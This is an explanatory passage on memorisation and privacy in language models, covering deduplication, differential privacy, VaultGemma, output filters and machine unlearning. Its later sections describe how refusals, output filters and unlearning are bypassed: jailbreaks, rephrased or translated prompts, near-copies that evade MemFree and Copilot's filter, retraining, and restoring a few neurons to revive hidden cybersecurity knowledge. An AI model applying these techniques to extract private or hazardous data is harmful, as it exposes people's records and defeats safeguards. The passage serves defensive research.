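Deduplication needs less judgement because software can find repeated text without interpreting it. Models memorise repeated text more readily, so removing the extra copies should reduce memorisation. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) tested this on C4, a collection of 360 million web documents. C4's creators had already removed some repeats, but one 61-word sentence about wedding designs still appeared 61,036 times.

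The team removed exact repeats of 50 tokens or more. Comparing every passage with every other would take far too long, so they joined the collection into one string and sorted every position by the text that starts there. For the word "banana", the sorted list is a, ana, anana, banana, na, nana. Entries that begin with the same text, such as "ana" and "anana", end up next to each other, so a single pass down the list finds every repeat.

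They also made a separate version of C4 without near-duplicate documents. Their software breaks each document into overlapping runs of five tokens and measures how many runs two documents share:

similarity = runs found in both documents ÷ runs found in either document

A shortcut called MinHash avoids comparing every pair of documents in full. With the team's settings, the chance that it selects a pair with similarity s for a closer check is 1 − (1 − s²⁰)⁴⁵⁰. That is 99.5% at a similarity of 0.8, 30% at 0.7 and 1.6% at 0.6. The software then treats a selected pair as duplicates if the number of edits needed to turn one document into the other is less than a fifth of the longer document's length.

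Lee and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on each version of C4 and generated 100,000 texts from each model without a prompt. The table shows the share of generated tokens that belonged to a run of at least 50 tokens copied exactly from the training data:

| Training data | After one pass | After two passes |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original C4 | 1.926% | 1.571% |
| Near-duplicate documents removed | 0.189% | 0.264% |
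| Exact repeats removed | 0.138% | 0.168% |

Deduplicating the training data cut copying by a factor of 10 to 14 after one pass through the data. It did not make the models worse at predicting new text, and it made the training sets studied up to 19% smaller, which saves computation.

The tenfold fall in copied text is weak evidence about private data, because Lee and colleagues counted advertisements and stock phrases in the same way as phone numbers, and noticed that much of the copied text was harmless. Deduplication does not protect a password or medical record that appears only once. It can also delete a repeated credit line but leave the text it belongs to, so a model learns the text without its source.

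### Why near-duplicates survive

Even the deduplicated models copied text more often when the prompt came from text that had duplicates in the original C4. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) examines the same models and suggests that any deduplication method fast enough to process hundreds of gigabytes will miss some duplicates.

Deduplication can miss copies. If two versions of a 100-token passage differ only in the 50th and 100th tokens, their longest matching run is 49 tokens, so a search for 50-token repeats misses them. A search for similar documents misses a passage that appears on many otherwise different pages.

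Shilov and colleagues looked for surviving copies in SlimPajama, a training set of 627 billion tokens whose creators had halved the data by removing similar documents. They picked 100 sequences of 100 tokens that each still appeared about 1,000 times. They estimate that each sequence had about 4,000 more versions within 14 edits. Removing every version that shared a 50-token run with the original would still leave about 2,500 within 20 edits. Some versions come from templates, such as Wikipedia articles about French communes that differ only in the name and a few facts.

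Inexact copies matter because models memorise text from them too. To measure how much each copy adds, the team planted canaries in the training data of four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. A copy with 10 of its 100 tokens replaced added at least 60% as much memorisation as an exact copy. A copy with half its tokens replaced added 13% to 19% as much.

Shilov and colleagues found that paraphrases added only 13% to 34% as much to memorisation as exact copies did, and that most of this effect came from words shared with the original. They measured memory of exact wording. The Hubble experiments tested whether a model could supply a fact about a person, so their finding that paraphrased biographies sometimes leaked more than identical ones does not necessarily conflict with this result. A diagnosis or home address needs protecting however it is worded, and software that compares wording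 may miss some versions.

Publishers who hide canaries in their pages can vary each copy slightly so that deduplication software is less likely to remove them. In *Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024), a membership test on a canary with ten identical copies had an AUC of 0.90. Changing four tokens in each copy lowered the AUC only to 0.87, and spreading the changes evenly usually left no repeated 50-token run for the software to find.

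Developers could search for shorter repeated passages, such as those of 20 tokens, but they would also delete more text that is useful. *FOLD* (2026) proposes a faster way to find near-duplicate documents in collections that keep growing. Faster searches should catch more copies, but developers cannot predict from any search how much a model will still memorise.

### What differential privacy guarantees

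Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect the trained model. Take two training sets, d and d′, that are identical except that only one of them contains a certain record. Training involves random choices, so either set could produce many different models. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models:

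P(M(d) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(d′) is in S) + δ

The inequality must also hold with d and d′ swapped. If ε and δ were both zero, the record would have no effect. If ε is 2, adding or removing the record can make any result at most e² (about 7.4) times as likely, apart from the small allowance δ.

*Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) recommends a δ smaller than 1/n, where n is the number of records. Otherwise, a procedure that published one record at random could satisfy the definition, with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n, even though it would expose somebody every time.

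The guarantee of differential privacy holds whatever else the adversary knows, and nothing anyone later does to the model can weaken it unless they use the private data again. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a practical guide, treats a privacy parameter (ε) of up to 1 as strong protection, up to 10 as reasonable and anything higher as weak.

### Private training, step by step

Abadi and colleagues changed ordinary training so that it meets the definition. Each step of their method works as follows:

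1. Pick a random batch of records, giving each record the same small chance q of selection.
2. Compute each record's gradient separately. Ordinary training needs only the average for the batch.
3. Clip each gradient, which means shrinking it to a fixed length C if it is longer than that: g becomes g ÷ max(1, length of g ÷ C).
4. Add up the clipped gradients, add random noise with a standard deviation of σ × C to every entry, and divide by the batch size.
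5. Adjust the weights using the result, and add the privacy cost of this step to a running total.

If C is 1 and σ is 4, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to length 1, while one of length 0.5 stays as it is. No single record can move the total by more than 1, and noise of about 4 in every direction makes that contribution hard to detect. A pattern shared by 1,000 records can move the total by up to 1,000, so the model can still learn it. Clipping alone gives no privacy guarantee, and it did nothing to stop the attack on averaged gradients in federated learning described earlier.

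The running total matters because every step reveals a little more about the data. ε grows roughly with q × √(number of steps) ÷ σ, so quadrupling the number of steps doubles it. Abadi and colleagues give an example with batches of 1% of the data, σ = 4, δ = 10⁻⁵ and 10,000 steps. The best earlier accounting method gave an upper bound on ε of about 9.34, while theirs gives about 1.26.

Erlingsson, Mironov and colleagues (2019) stress in *That which we call private* that better accounting proves a tighter limit on leakage without changing the trained model or how much it leaks. Two published values of ε are therefore hard to compare unless the developers used equally good accounting.

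### The limit on membership inference

The definition leads directly to a limit on every membership test, including LiRA. Let S be the set of models for which the test flags a certain record. If the record was in the training data, the chance of a flag is P(M(d) is in S), which is the true-positive rate. If it was not, the chance is P(M(d′) is in S), which is the false-positive rate. Substituting these into the definition gives:

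true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

*Optimal Noise Adding Mechanisms for Approximate Differential Privacy* (2013) also swaps the two datasets to get a second limit, which matters when ε is large:

true-positive rate ≤ 1 − (1 − false-positive rate − δ) ÷ e^ε

Under differential privacy with ε = 2 and a negligible δ, a membership test with a false-positive rate of 0.1% can detect at most e² × 0.1%, or about 0.74%, of members, even if the adversary has the weights and every other training record. If 1% of 100,000 candidates were members, a test that reached this limit would flag about 7 members and 99 non-members, so about 93% of the records it flagged would be non-members.

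*Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) uses the connection between ε and an adversary's error rates to answer the complaint that nobody knows how to choose ε. A developer can start from the error rates an adversary would need to succeed and work back to the ε that rules them out.

Known attacks often fall far short of the limit that differential privacy places on their success. Erlingsson and colleagues ran a simple loss-based attack on a model of shopping habits trained with ε = 10. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the attack identified 7.8% of the training set's members, barely better than the 5% expected from guessing, although the limit at that ε is almost 100%. Choosing a high ε because of such results would be risky, since this attack was weak by current standards and Feng and Tramèr came close to the limit by tampering with the base model.

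### When the same secret appears several times

The protection differential privacy gives depends on what counts as one record. What NIST calls *event-level privacy*, for example, protects a single transaction or row. A person with 200 emails in the training data would have a guarantee for each email, but a much weaker one for anything the emails reveal together. Protecting all of one person's data as a single unit avoids this, if the developer knows which records belong to whom. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) gives official US advice on judging claims of differential privacy.

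Now suppose that a password appears in five protected units, each with ε = 2. To compare training with and without the password, remove the units one at a time. Each removal can change a probability by a factor of e², so all five can change it by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The table applies both limits at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, ignoring δ:

| Units containing the secret | Combined ε | Most members a test could catch |
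|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 2 | 0.74% |
| 2 | 4 | 5.5% |
| 3 | 6 | 40% |
| 4 | 8 | 99.97% |
| 5 | 10 | 99.995% |

With five copies of a secret in the training data, the privacy guarantee no longer rules out near-certain detection. Actual leakage may be far lower, and more detailed accounting can sometimes prove a tighter limit. Still, developers have to remove duplicates before private training if the stated ε is to give a repeated secret much protection. Near-duplicates count as separate units, so any copies that deduplication misses also weaken the guarantee.

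### VaultGemma

*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a 1-billion-parameter language model that Google pretrained entirely with differential privacy. At its release, the model was the largest open-weight model pretrained this way. Google trained it on the same 13 trillion tokens as its ordinary Gemma 2 27B model, after filtering out some personal information.

The guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words. Google's software packs short documents together and splits long ones, so a long page about one person may span several sequences. Some documents also appear in the training data up to seven times, though most sources contribute each document fewer than three times. Each repeat counts as a separate sequence under the guarantee, so the calculation above gives a combined ε of 14 for a sequence that appears seven times.

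The team ran the standard completion test on about a million training passages. VaultGemma never produced the true ending, exactly or with up to 10% of it edited, while every ordinary Gemma model in the comparison had memorised a detectable amount. This is encouraging, especially because the training data contained repeated documents, but the test does not measure the small generation probabilities that attackers can exploit through sampling. VaultGemma is also a weaker model, and the comparison included no ordinary model of similar ability, so some of the difference may come from poorer prediction in general.

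The table compares its benchmark scores with those of an ordinary model of the same size and of GPT-2, which dates from 2019:

| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ARC-E (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google's team concludes that private training now produces models about as useful as models trained without it roughly five years earlier. In this table, the largest gap to Gemma 3 is in general knowledge, which fits Feldman's argument that models need to memorise rare cases.

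### Why large private models are expensive

Private training adds noise to every weight, so the total length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of weights. VaultGemma's noise level, σ, was about 0.61. With a billion weights, the length of the noise is:

0.61 × √1,000,000,000 ≈ 19,000

One sequence can contribute at most 1 on the same scale, so the shared signal has to come from a very large batch. Google used about 518,000 sequences in each of 100,000 steps, on 2,048 chips. In total, it processed about 53 trillion tokens, four times the size of the dataset.

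Differentially private training is also slow and takes a lot of memory, because it computes a separate gradient for every record. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, reports that results depend heavily on settings such as the clipping length and the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, and that private training can amplify existing biases. This is probably because a small group has few records to outweigh the added noise.

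Developers of ordinary models can avoid much of the work of tuning a large model by finding good settings on a small one and reusing them. Wang, Bu and Zhang (2026), in *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization*, show that the usual rules for transferring settings fail in differentially private training, because a wider network has more noise relative to its signal. They propose new rules that keep this ratio constant. The rules worked in tests on models up to GPT-2, which is far smaller than current commercial models.

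*JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes Google's software for private training, reports that Google has privately fine-tuned models with several billion parameters. The paper's example of private pretraining is VaultGemma, and no developer seems to have released a larger privately pretrained model since.

### Private models and false statements

A privately trained model may also make more factual errors. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. The team picked 355 of these, on science and AI topics, because they were too recent to be in GPT-J's pretraining data, and chose the rest at random. They then gave the model the titles of the 355 and had it write the articles. An automated checker split each article into separate claims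 and compared them with the real one. The average share of claims that the checker accepted was:

| Fine-tuning | AI topics | Science topics |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Private, ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |
| Private, ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Ordinary | 37.7% | 56.1% |

The privately tuned models scored about the same as the model with no fine-tuning, so they had mostly failed to learn the new facts. They still wrote full articles on the topics but filled them with invented details. Human raters found a larger gap between the ordinary and private models than the checker did. Among the better articles, the real Wikipedia page supported 54% of the ordinary model's claims but only 32% of those from the private model with ε = 16.

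A developer could easily overlook this problem because the private models often predicted the real articles better than the ordinary model did, even though they made more factual errors. Private fine-tuning did not noticeably damage GPT-J's knowledge from pretraining.

Some of this loss is unavoidable, because the guarantee limits what a model can learn from any one record, whether it is a secret or a useful fact. Ramesh and colleagues found that a privately trained model learned a fact only if it appeared several times, and that with a stricter ε, even the highest number of repeats they tried was not enough. A hospital that uses private fine-tuning to protect its patients should check the model's output for factual accuracy as well as fluency.

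### Is public pretraining data really public?

Most developers avoid private pretraining by starting from a model already pretrained on public data, then fine-tuning it privately on their own records. *Advancing Differential Privacy* (2023) reports that this has caused only modest performance losses for language models such as BERT and GPT-2. For image models, public pretraining can bring large gains. *Position* (Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini, 2022) reports that the best private model trained only on ImageNet reached about 39% accuracy with ε = 8. A private model pretrained on 4 billion web images reached 86.8% with ε = 1, about the same as a model with no privacy protection.

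Tramèr and colleagues object to calling a privately fine-tuned model private, because the guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data. They describe a real man, Peter W., whose phone number GPT-2 memorised from a report he sent to the government. If a company privately fine-tuned GPT-2 on its customers' messages with ε = 0.1 and advertised the model as privacy-preserving, Peter could type his name and the model would complete his number. The company could truthfully say that its guarantee holds, but that would be unlikely to satisfy Peter.

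Training data can include information that people never chose to publish. GPT-2's training data included a log of a private online conversation that somebody had posted. Tramèr and colleagues cite a press report that GitHub Copilot had memorised the key to a cryptocurrency wallet, which let another user withdraw money from the wallet. If the report is accurate, the incident is an exception to the apparent lack of real thefts of memorised data.

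One reply is that whoever published the data caused the leak, and that companies only need to explain what their guarantee covers. Tramèr and colleagues answer that a model can spread personal details far beyond where they were posted, and that people already find differential privacy hard to understand without having to distinguish public from private data. They are right about the label "private", but the guarantee still holds for the fine-tuning data. A hospital that fine-tunes a public model privately still protects its patients, and it should say that the protection does not extend to people in the pretraining data. Developers could protect those people too by pretraining on carefully chosen or consented data, or by pretraining privately, as Google did with VaultGemma.

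The same paper questions whether the strong benchmark results would carry over to sensitive data. Every class in CIFAR-10 also appears in ImageNet, so a model pretrained on ImageNet has little left to learn from CIFAR-10. Medical scans look much less like ordinary web images. The paper acknowledges later work that came close to non-private accuracy on chest X-rays, but that work did not include a model trained privately from scratch for comparison, so it is unclear how much the public data helped.

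Another objection to training with differential privacy is that the best results come from large models that people cannot run on their own devices. Users then have to send their private questions to a company's servers, where differential privacy in training does not protect them. Dragos has found thefts of prompts, which show that this risk is real. A hospital can avoid it by running an open model on its own computers, and smaller models have become more capable since the objection was first made.

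## Defences applied after training

Developers often learn that a model leaks private data, or receive a request to delete such data, only after training. They can then train the model to refuse requests for the data, filter its output to block the data, or try to remove the data by changing the weights.

Refusal training is usually the easiest of these defences to apply. The developer fine-tunes the model on examples in which it declines to recite a novel or give out a home address. This can leave the memorised text in the weights, as the ChatGPT extractions showed. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, list several known ways round refusals, including jailbreaks (prompts written to get past safety training) and fine-tuning on a handful of examples.

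### Filters for exact copies

A provider can use an output filter to compare the model's output with the training data and withhold anything that matches, even when the model fails to refuse. In 2022, GitHub Copilot had an optional filter that blocked suggestions sharing about 150 characters with public code. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues tested this filter and built a stricter one in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022).

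A filter that checks only finished outputs has a practical drawback. If the model is very confident in a memorised passage, it produces the same passage on every retry, and the user gets nothing. The team's own filter, MemFree decoding, therefore checks each token during generation:

1. The model proposes the next token.
2. The software looks up the run of ten tokens that ends with it in an index of the training data.
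3. If the run is in the index, the software sets that token's probability to zero, and the model picks another.

The index is a Bloom filter, a compact table that never misses a stored run but occasionally reports a match for one it hasn't stored. For an 800-gigabyte training set, an index of every ten-token run took up 40.5 gigabytes, and one of only the runs that occurred more than once took up 1.6 gigabytes.

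The smaller index covers the text that models are most likely to memorise, but it lets through a phone number that appeared on only one page. Even the full index can miss a short secret. If a phone number is six tokens long and the words around it differ from those on the original page, no run of ten tokens matches.

### Why near-copies get through

MemFree guarantees only that the output contains no exact run of ten tokens from its index. A copy with every tenth token changed can meet that condition and still be 90% identical to the original. Ippolito and colleagues found that models produced such near-copies without special prompting. When the filter blocked a token, the model might misspell a word, change the punctuation or write "&" for "and", then continue with the memorised text. The rest of the passage is often still the most probable continuation after a small change.

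Copilot's filter had the same weakness. It stopped Copilot from completing a well-known function from the video game *Quake*. But when the preceding code used French variable names, Copilot produced the same function with French names, and the filter found no match. A French programmer could get this result without trying to evade the filter.

One study found up to twice as many memorised passages when it counted near-copies as well as exact ones. According to the study, its similarity score misses some near-copies and wrongly flags other text. A provider that relies on such a score therefore has to choose between letting some copies through and blocking harmless text.

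A filter that blocks only passages found in the training data can also reveal membership, because an adversary can infer from a block that the developer trained on that passage. Filters do not help once an adversary has the model's weights.

### Retraining on separate shards

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. The surest method is to delete the data and train a new model from scratch. Researchers call this exact unlearning, because the new model has never seen the data.

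Retraining a large model costs about as much as training it the first time, but a developer who plans ahead can retrain only part of the system. The best-known design, SISA (short for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated), works as follows:

1. Divide the data into shards, with each record in only one of them.
2. Train a separate model on each shard, one slice of data at a time, and save a copy before each slice.
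3. Combine the models' answers, for example by majority vote.
4. To delete a record, go back to the copy saved before its slice and retrain that one model without the record.

Suppose there are 20 shards with 10 slices each, and training uses each slice once. A deleted record is equally likely to be in any slice, so the developer has to repeat 5.5 slices on average:

1/20 × 5.5/10 = 2.75% of the original training

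Sharding saves less retraining when many people request deletion at once. If 100 requests fall at random across 20 shards, the expected number of shards affected is 20 × (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰), or about 19.9, so almost every shard's model needs retraining.

Sharding also makes the system less accurate, because each model learns from only a twentieth of the data. If Feldman's argument holds, accuracy would probably fall most on rare cases, since only one of the 20 models was trained on a given one-off scan and the others can outvote it. The design suits small classifiers better than chatbots, which depend on one large model trained on all the data. It works only if the developer finds every copy of the record, including near-duplicates in other shards.

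A hospital that fine-tunes a public model could apply the idea with less computation by training a separate set of LoRA weights for each group of patients. If a patient asked for deletion, the hospital would retrain only the small set for that patient's group.

### Approximate methods

Most unlearning methods for language models adjust the finished model instead of retraining it. Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* that some of these methods leave the weights unchanged. One kind adds examples to the prompt to steer the model away from the unwanted data. Another trains a second model to memorise that data and subtracts its scores from the original model's. Anyone with the original weights can skip the added step and recover the data.

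Methods that change the weights usually fine-tune the model on a forget set, which contains the data to remove. Most also use a retain set of other data, on which the model should behave as before.

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by raising the loss on the forget set. A common version, gradient difference, also trains normally on the retain set. It minimises:

−(loss on the forget set) + α × (loss on the retain set)

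The number α sets the balance between the two. Gradient ascent lowers the correct token's score in proportion to 1 − P, where P is the token's probability. The effect is weak while P is high and strongest when P is close to zero and there is almost nothing left to suppress. Unless the developer stops it in time, the training keeps lowering the score and can ruin the model's other abilities.

Preference-based methods adapt the training that teaches chatbots which answers people prefer. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) treats the memorised answer as a rejected one and compares its current probability with its probability in the original model. If r is the ratio of the two and β is a setting chosen by the developer, NPO multiplies the gradient-ascent push by:

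2r^β ÷ (1 + r^β)

With β = 1, this factor starts at 1 and falls to about 0.02 once the answer is a hundredth as likely as before, so training puts less pressure on the model to make the answer even less likely. A simpler version, SimNPO, does not use the original model. AltPO also rewards plausible alternative answers, which makes the model less likely to produce gibberish.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes the signals that pass between a model's layers. On text from the forget set, it pushes the signals at a chosen layer towards a fixed random pattern. On text from the retain set, it keeps them close to their original values. The later layers then receive noise whenever the unwanted topic comes up. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* describes a simple way to remove this noise, which mostly restored the model's coherence on hazardous topics and brought back a significant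 proportion, but not all, of its hazardous knowledge.

### Good scores and leaked answers

In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts Amherst tested whether models that score well on standard unlearning tests also withstand deliberate questioning. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors, then used six methods to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of those authors.

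Their main standard measure, forget quality, is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the unlearned model with one that was never trained on the forgotten authors. A score near 1 means the test found no difference. With 20 authors to forget, the two methods that changed only the prompt scored 0.001 and 0.006, so the team attacked only the four methods that changed the weights.

For the attack, another language model wrote questions in eight styles, such as role-play and sentence completion, and reworded those that failed. A judge model scored how much of the true answer each response revealed, from 0 to 1, and any score above 0.2 counted as a leak. The attacks covered 40 questions about two forgotten authors:

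| Method | Forget quality | Attacked responses that leaked |
|---|---:|---:|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |
| No unlearning | – | 87.5% |

By this measure, unlearning reduced leakage by only 3 to 15 percentage points. Even the style closest to a plain question succeeded at least 77.5% of the time against every method. The methods could still get high forget-quality scores because that measure compares the probabilities of right and wrong answers without checking what the model writes, and because a test on only 40 questions can easily miss a difference.

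The leak rates are probably too high, though. A person who checked ten responses agreed with the judge on seven. In two of the other three, the judge counted a wrong answer that the model had invented as a leak. One of these answers described an author's parents as an architect and a journalist, but in the training data they were a florist and a game developer. A model never trained on data about these authors would also invent answers, and the judge would presumably flag some of them. Gupta and colleagues do not seem to report that rate, so it is hard to tell how much of the 72.8% is real leakage.

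Some of the leaks are clearly real. After AltPO, the model named the literary prize that one invented author had won, and after NPO it reproduced a 27-word answer verbatim. The paper's main example is weaker evidence of a leak. After SimNPO, the model correctly gave Kuwait City as an author's birthplace, but the author's surname, Al-Kuwaiti, makes that easy to guess.

Simply translating the questions into seven other languages produced leaks in 2.95% of responses. The team measured these leaks by word overlap, so the figure can't be compared with the others.

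A low test score can also mean that a model has stopped answering. *Auditing Post-Training Unlearning in Diffusion Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes an experiment that suppressed internal patterns linked to cybersecurity. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell to 26.8%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. But when the model could write freely, it returned nothing for 91 of 100 prompts, and it returned nothing for 90 when random noise of the same strength was applied instead.

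### A stricter test of removal

Deeb and Roger had proposed a stricter standard in 2024. Suppose a model has learned that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If unlearning really removes that fact, the final weights should be no different from what they would have been had the true year been 1949. In symbols, where Y is the answer, θ is the original weights and U(θ) is the weights after unlearning:

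I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so they devised a test:

1. Collect facts that nobody could work out from one another, such as the years of various historical events.
2. Use an unlearning method on all of them.
3. Retrain the model on four-fifths of the facts.
4. Test it on the remaining fifth.

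The retraining does not teach the model the held-back facts, so if the model can answer questions about them again, the information must have remained in the weights.

They tested gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, mainly on Llama 3 8B. For facts learned in pretraining, retraining brought accuracy back to at least 88% of the level the original model reached after the same retraining. Guessing accounts for part of that accuracy, since each question had four options. In one experiment, they strengthened RMU until the model's accuracy on material it was supposed to keep fell to 25%, and retraining still recovered most of the forgotten facts.

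The test gave a different result on invented people's birthdays, which Deeb and Roger first had to teach the model by fine-tuning. Retraining still recovered the birthdays after RMU, but after the other two methods it recovered less than 35% of the original accuracy, roughly what guessing would give. They therefore limit the 88% figure to facts learned in pretraining. They suspect that changes made by fine-tuning are shallow and easier to reverse, but they tested only one such dataset.

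Unlearning may not be enough for a hospital that wants to remove patients' records from a fine-tuned model. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the postcodes, blood types and other details of 400 invented people, then had it unlearn some of them. After one form of gradient ascent, the model answered direct questions with nonsense, but the team could still recover up to 97% of the forgotten postcodes from its token probabilities.

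Gradient ascent pushed the correct characters to the bottom of the model's ranking, so researchers could recover the postcodes by taking the least probable letter or digit at each step. A model that has never seen a phone number gives each digit a probability of about 10%, so a digit at 0.001% stands out as much as one at 99%. Unlearning should therefore aim for the probabilities of a model that never saw the data, rather than the lowest possible ones.

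An attack may work on private details but not on other knowledge, or the other way round. Earlier researchers had recovered unlearned facts by storing a model's weights at lower precision, but Hu and colleagues found that this method recovered little of the private information.

### Inside 23 unlearned models

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, published in November 2026 as part of Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap examined how cybersecurity knowledge is hidden in public models that other researchers had trained to forget it. They conclude that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

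The detailed figures come from a Chinese press report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026). In the usual test, a model chooses A, B, C or D, and some of the unlearned models did little better than guessing. Shone and Dunlap instead compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the four answers. On questions the models had answered correctly before unlearning, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first most of the time.

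The models' answers were hidden in two main ways. In some models, cybersecurity text sets off a disturbance that scrambles later calculations, which Shone and Dunlap compare to a backdoor triggered by the topic itself. According to 凤凰网, the methods that looked most successful on the usual test worked this way. For two of the methods, K-FADE and CUT, removing a single direction of change from the internal signals raised the share of right answers that ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%.

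In other models, the right answer seems to form in the middle layers, and the last layers then suppress it. Gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR all had this effect. They caused a 3- to 50-fold increase in the activity of certain neurons that respond to all kinds of text, or an increase of hundreds of times in TAR's case.

Each model had about 460,000 neurons. In several models, restoring a few dozen neurons to their earlier state made some of the suppressed answers rank first again. The facts themselves are spread much more widely. The companion study *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that many neurons usually have to be changed before a model gets a fact wrong. According to the press report, the number was between 44 and 273 for 15 of the 18 facts tested. If restoring a few dozen neurons can bring back answers to many questions,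 the unlearning probably added a mechanism that suppresses answers and left most of the facts in place.

The other nine models may still contain the knowledge, since a disturbance strong enough to scramble their answers would also lower their scores on the probability test. The study also concerns knowledge of a whole field, so its figures do not show how well the same methods remove one person's details.

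### Is hiding enough?

Data hidden in a model does no harm if nobody can extract it. Someone using a chatbot through a website cannot restore disabled neurons, retrain the model or see which tokens it ranks as least likely. Deeb and Roger accept that making information hard enough to access may be sufficient for safety, without removing it completely.

They object that nobody can test every jailbreak, so developers tend to overestimate how hard the information is to reach. RMU, for example, withstood many automated attacks before people broke it with handwritten prompts. Hu and colleagues go further and argue that an auditor has to inspect the model's internals to confirm that private data is gone.

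The case for suppression is sound in principle, but the methods tested so far have not worked well. Gupta and colleagues used only prompts, so restricting users to black-box access would not have stopped the attacks. Even allowing for the judge's mistakes, the unlearned models leaked almost as much as the original.

Attackers may not stay limited to black-box access. A provider that lets customers fine-tune its model also lets them attempt Deeb and Roger's retraining, and a company may later publish its model's weights or have them stolen. If a model's weights are open, suppression offers little protection against anyone with the skill to undo it.

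The answer also depends on what the developer has promised. If the aim is to keep most people from getting hacking advice, making that advice harder to extract is worthwhile even if a few experts still succeed. But if a patient asks a hospital to erase their record, suppressing the record while it remains in the weights may not satisfy the legal duties described earlier. The hospital should at least not tell the patient that the record is gone.

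### Methods that aim for deeper removal

Several newer methods try to find where a model stores unwanted knowledge before changing it. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) presents PISCES, which breaks a model's weights down into parts that correspond to concepts, such as Harry Potter or guns. It edits the parts for the target concept, then rebuilds the weights. Because the edit changes the weights, an adversary who downloads the model cannot just switch it off, as they could a filter. *Mechanistic Unlearning* reports that the choice of which components to train strongly affects how robust unlearning is.

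Other methods try to make the knowledge hard to relearn. RepNoise adds noise to the model's internal representations of harmful material. Deeb and Roger ran their retraining test on a RepNoise model supplied by the method's developers. After they tried many training settings, the model did as well on the held-back questions as the original model did after fine-tuning. TAR's developers had already found that TAR, another such method, fails against LoRA-style fine-tuning. A claim that a model resists fine-tuning therefore means little unless the tester has tried many settings and several kinds of fine-tuning.

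*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) looks for leftover data in the internal summary from which a model computes its token scores, and proposes a way to remove it. Some changes to this summary add the same amount c to every token's score. They have no effect on the probabilities, because the standard formula cancels them:

e^(s₁ + c) ÷ (e^(s₁ + c) + e^(s₂ + c) + …) = e^(s₁) ÷ (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + …)

Information stored in such a change would not affect the next token's probabilities, so a test of those probabilities would miss it. Someone with the weights could still read it.

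A developer can also prepare during training to remove knowledge later. Anthropic, working with the company AE Studio, has tried a method called GRAM that adds neurons to every layer and divides them into compartments, one for each category of dual-use knowledge (knowledge with both harmless and dangerous uses). When the model trains on text from one category, only that category's compartment changes, so the developer can later remove it. GRAM resembles sharding, but it does not split up the model's general knowledge. The results are preliminary, and Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its production models.

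Keeping knowledge out of a model from the start still seems to work better than removing it later. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes models trained on data with individual tokens about an unwanted subject filtered out. This filtering was ten times more robust to hostile fine-tuning than a leading unlearning method. For models with 1.8 billion parameters, it made training about 7,000 times less efficient at teaching the subject.

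Filtering and compartments both require the developer to decide before training what it may later want to remove. The developer can do this for a subject such as cybersecurity, but cannot know in advance which of millions of people will ask for their data to be deleted.
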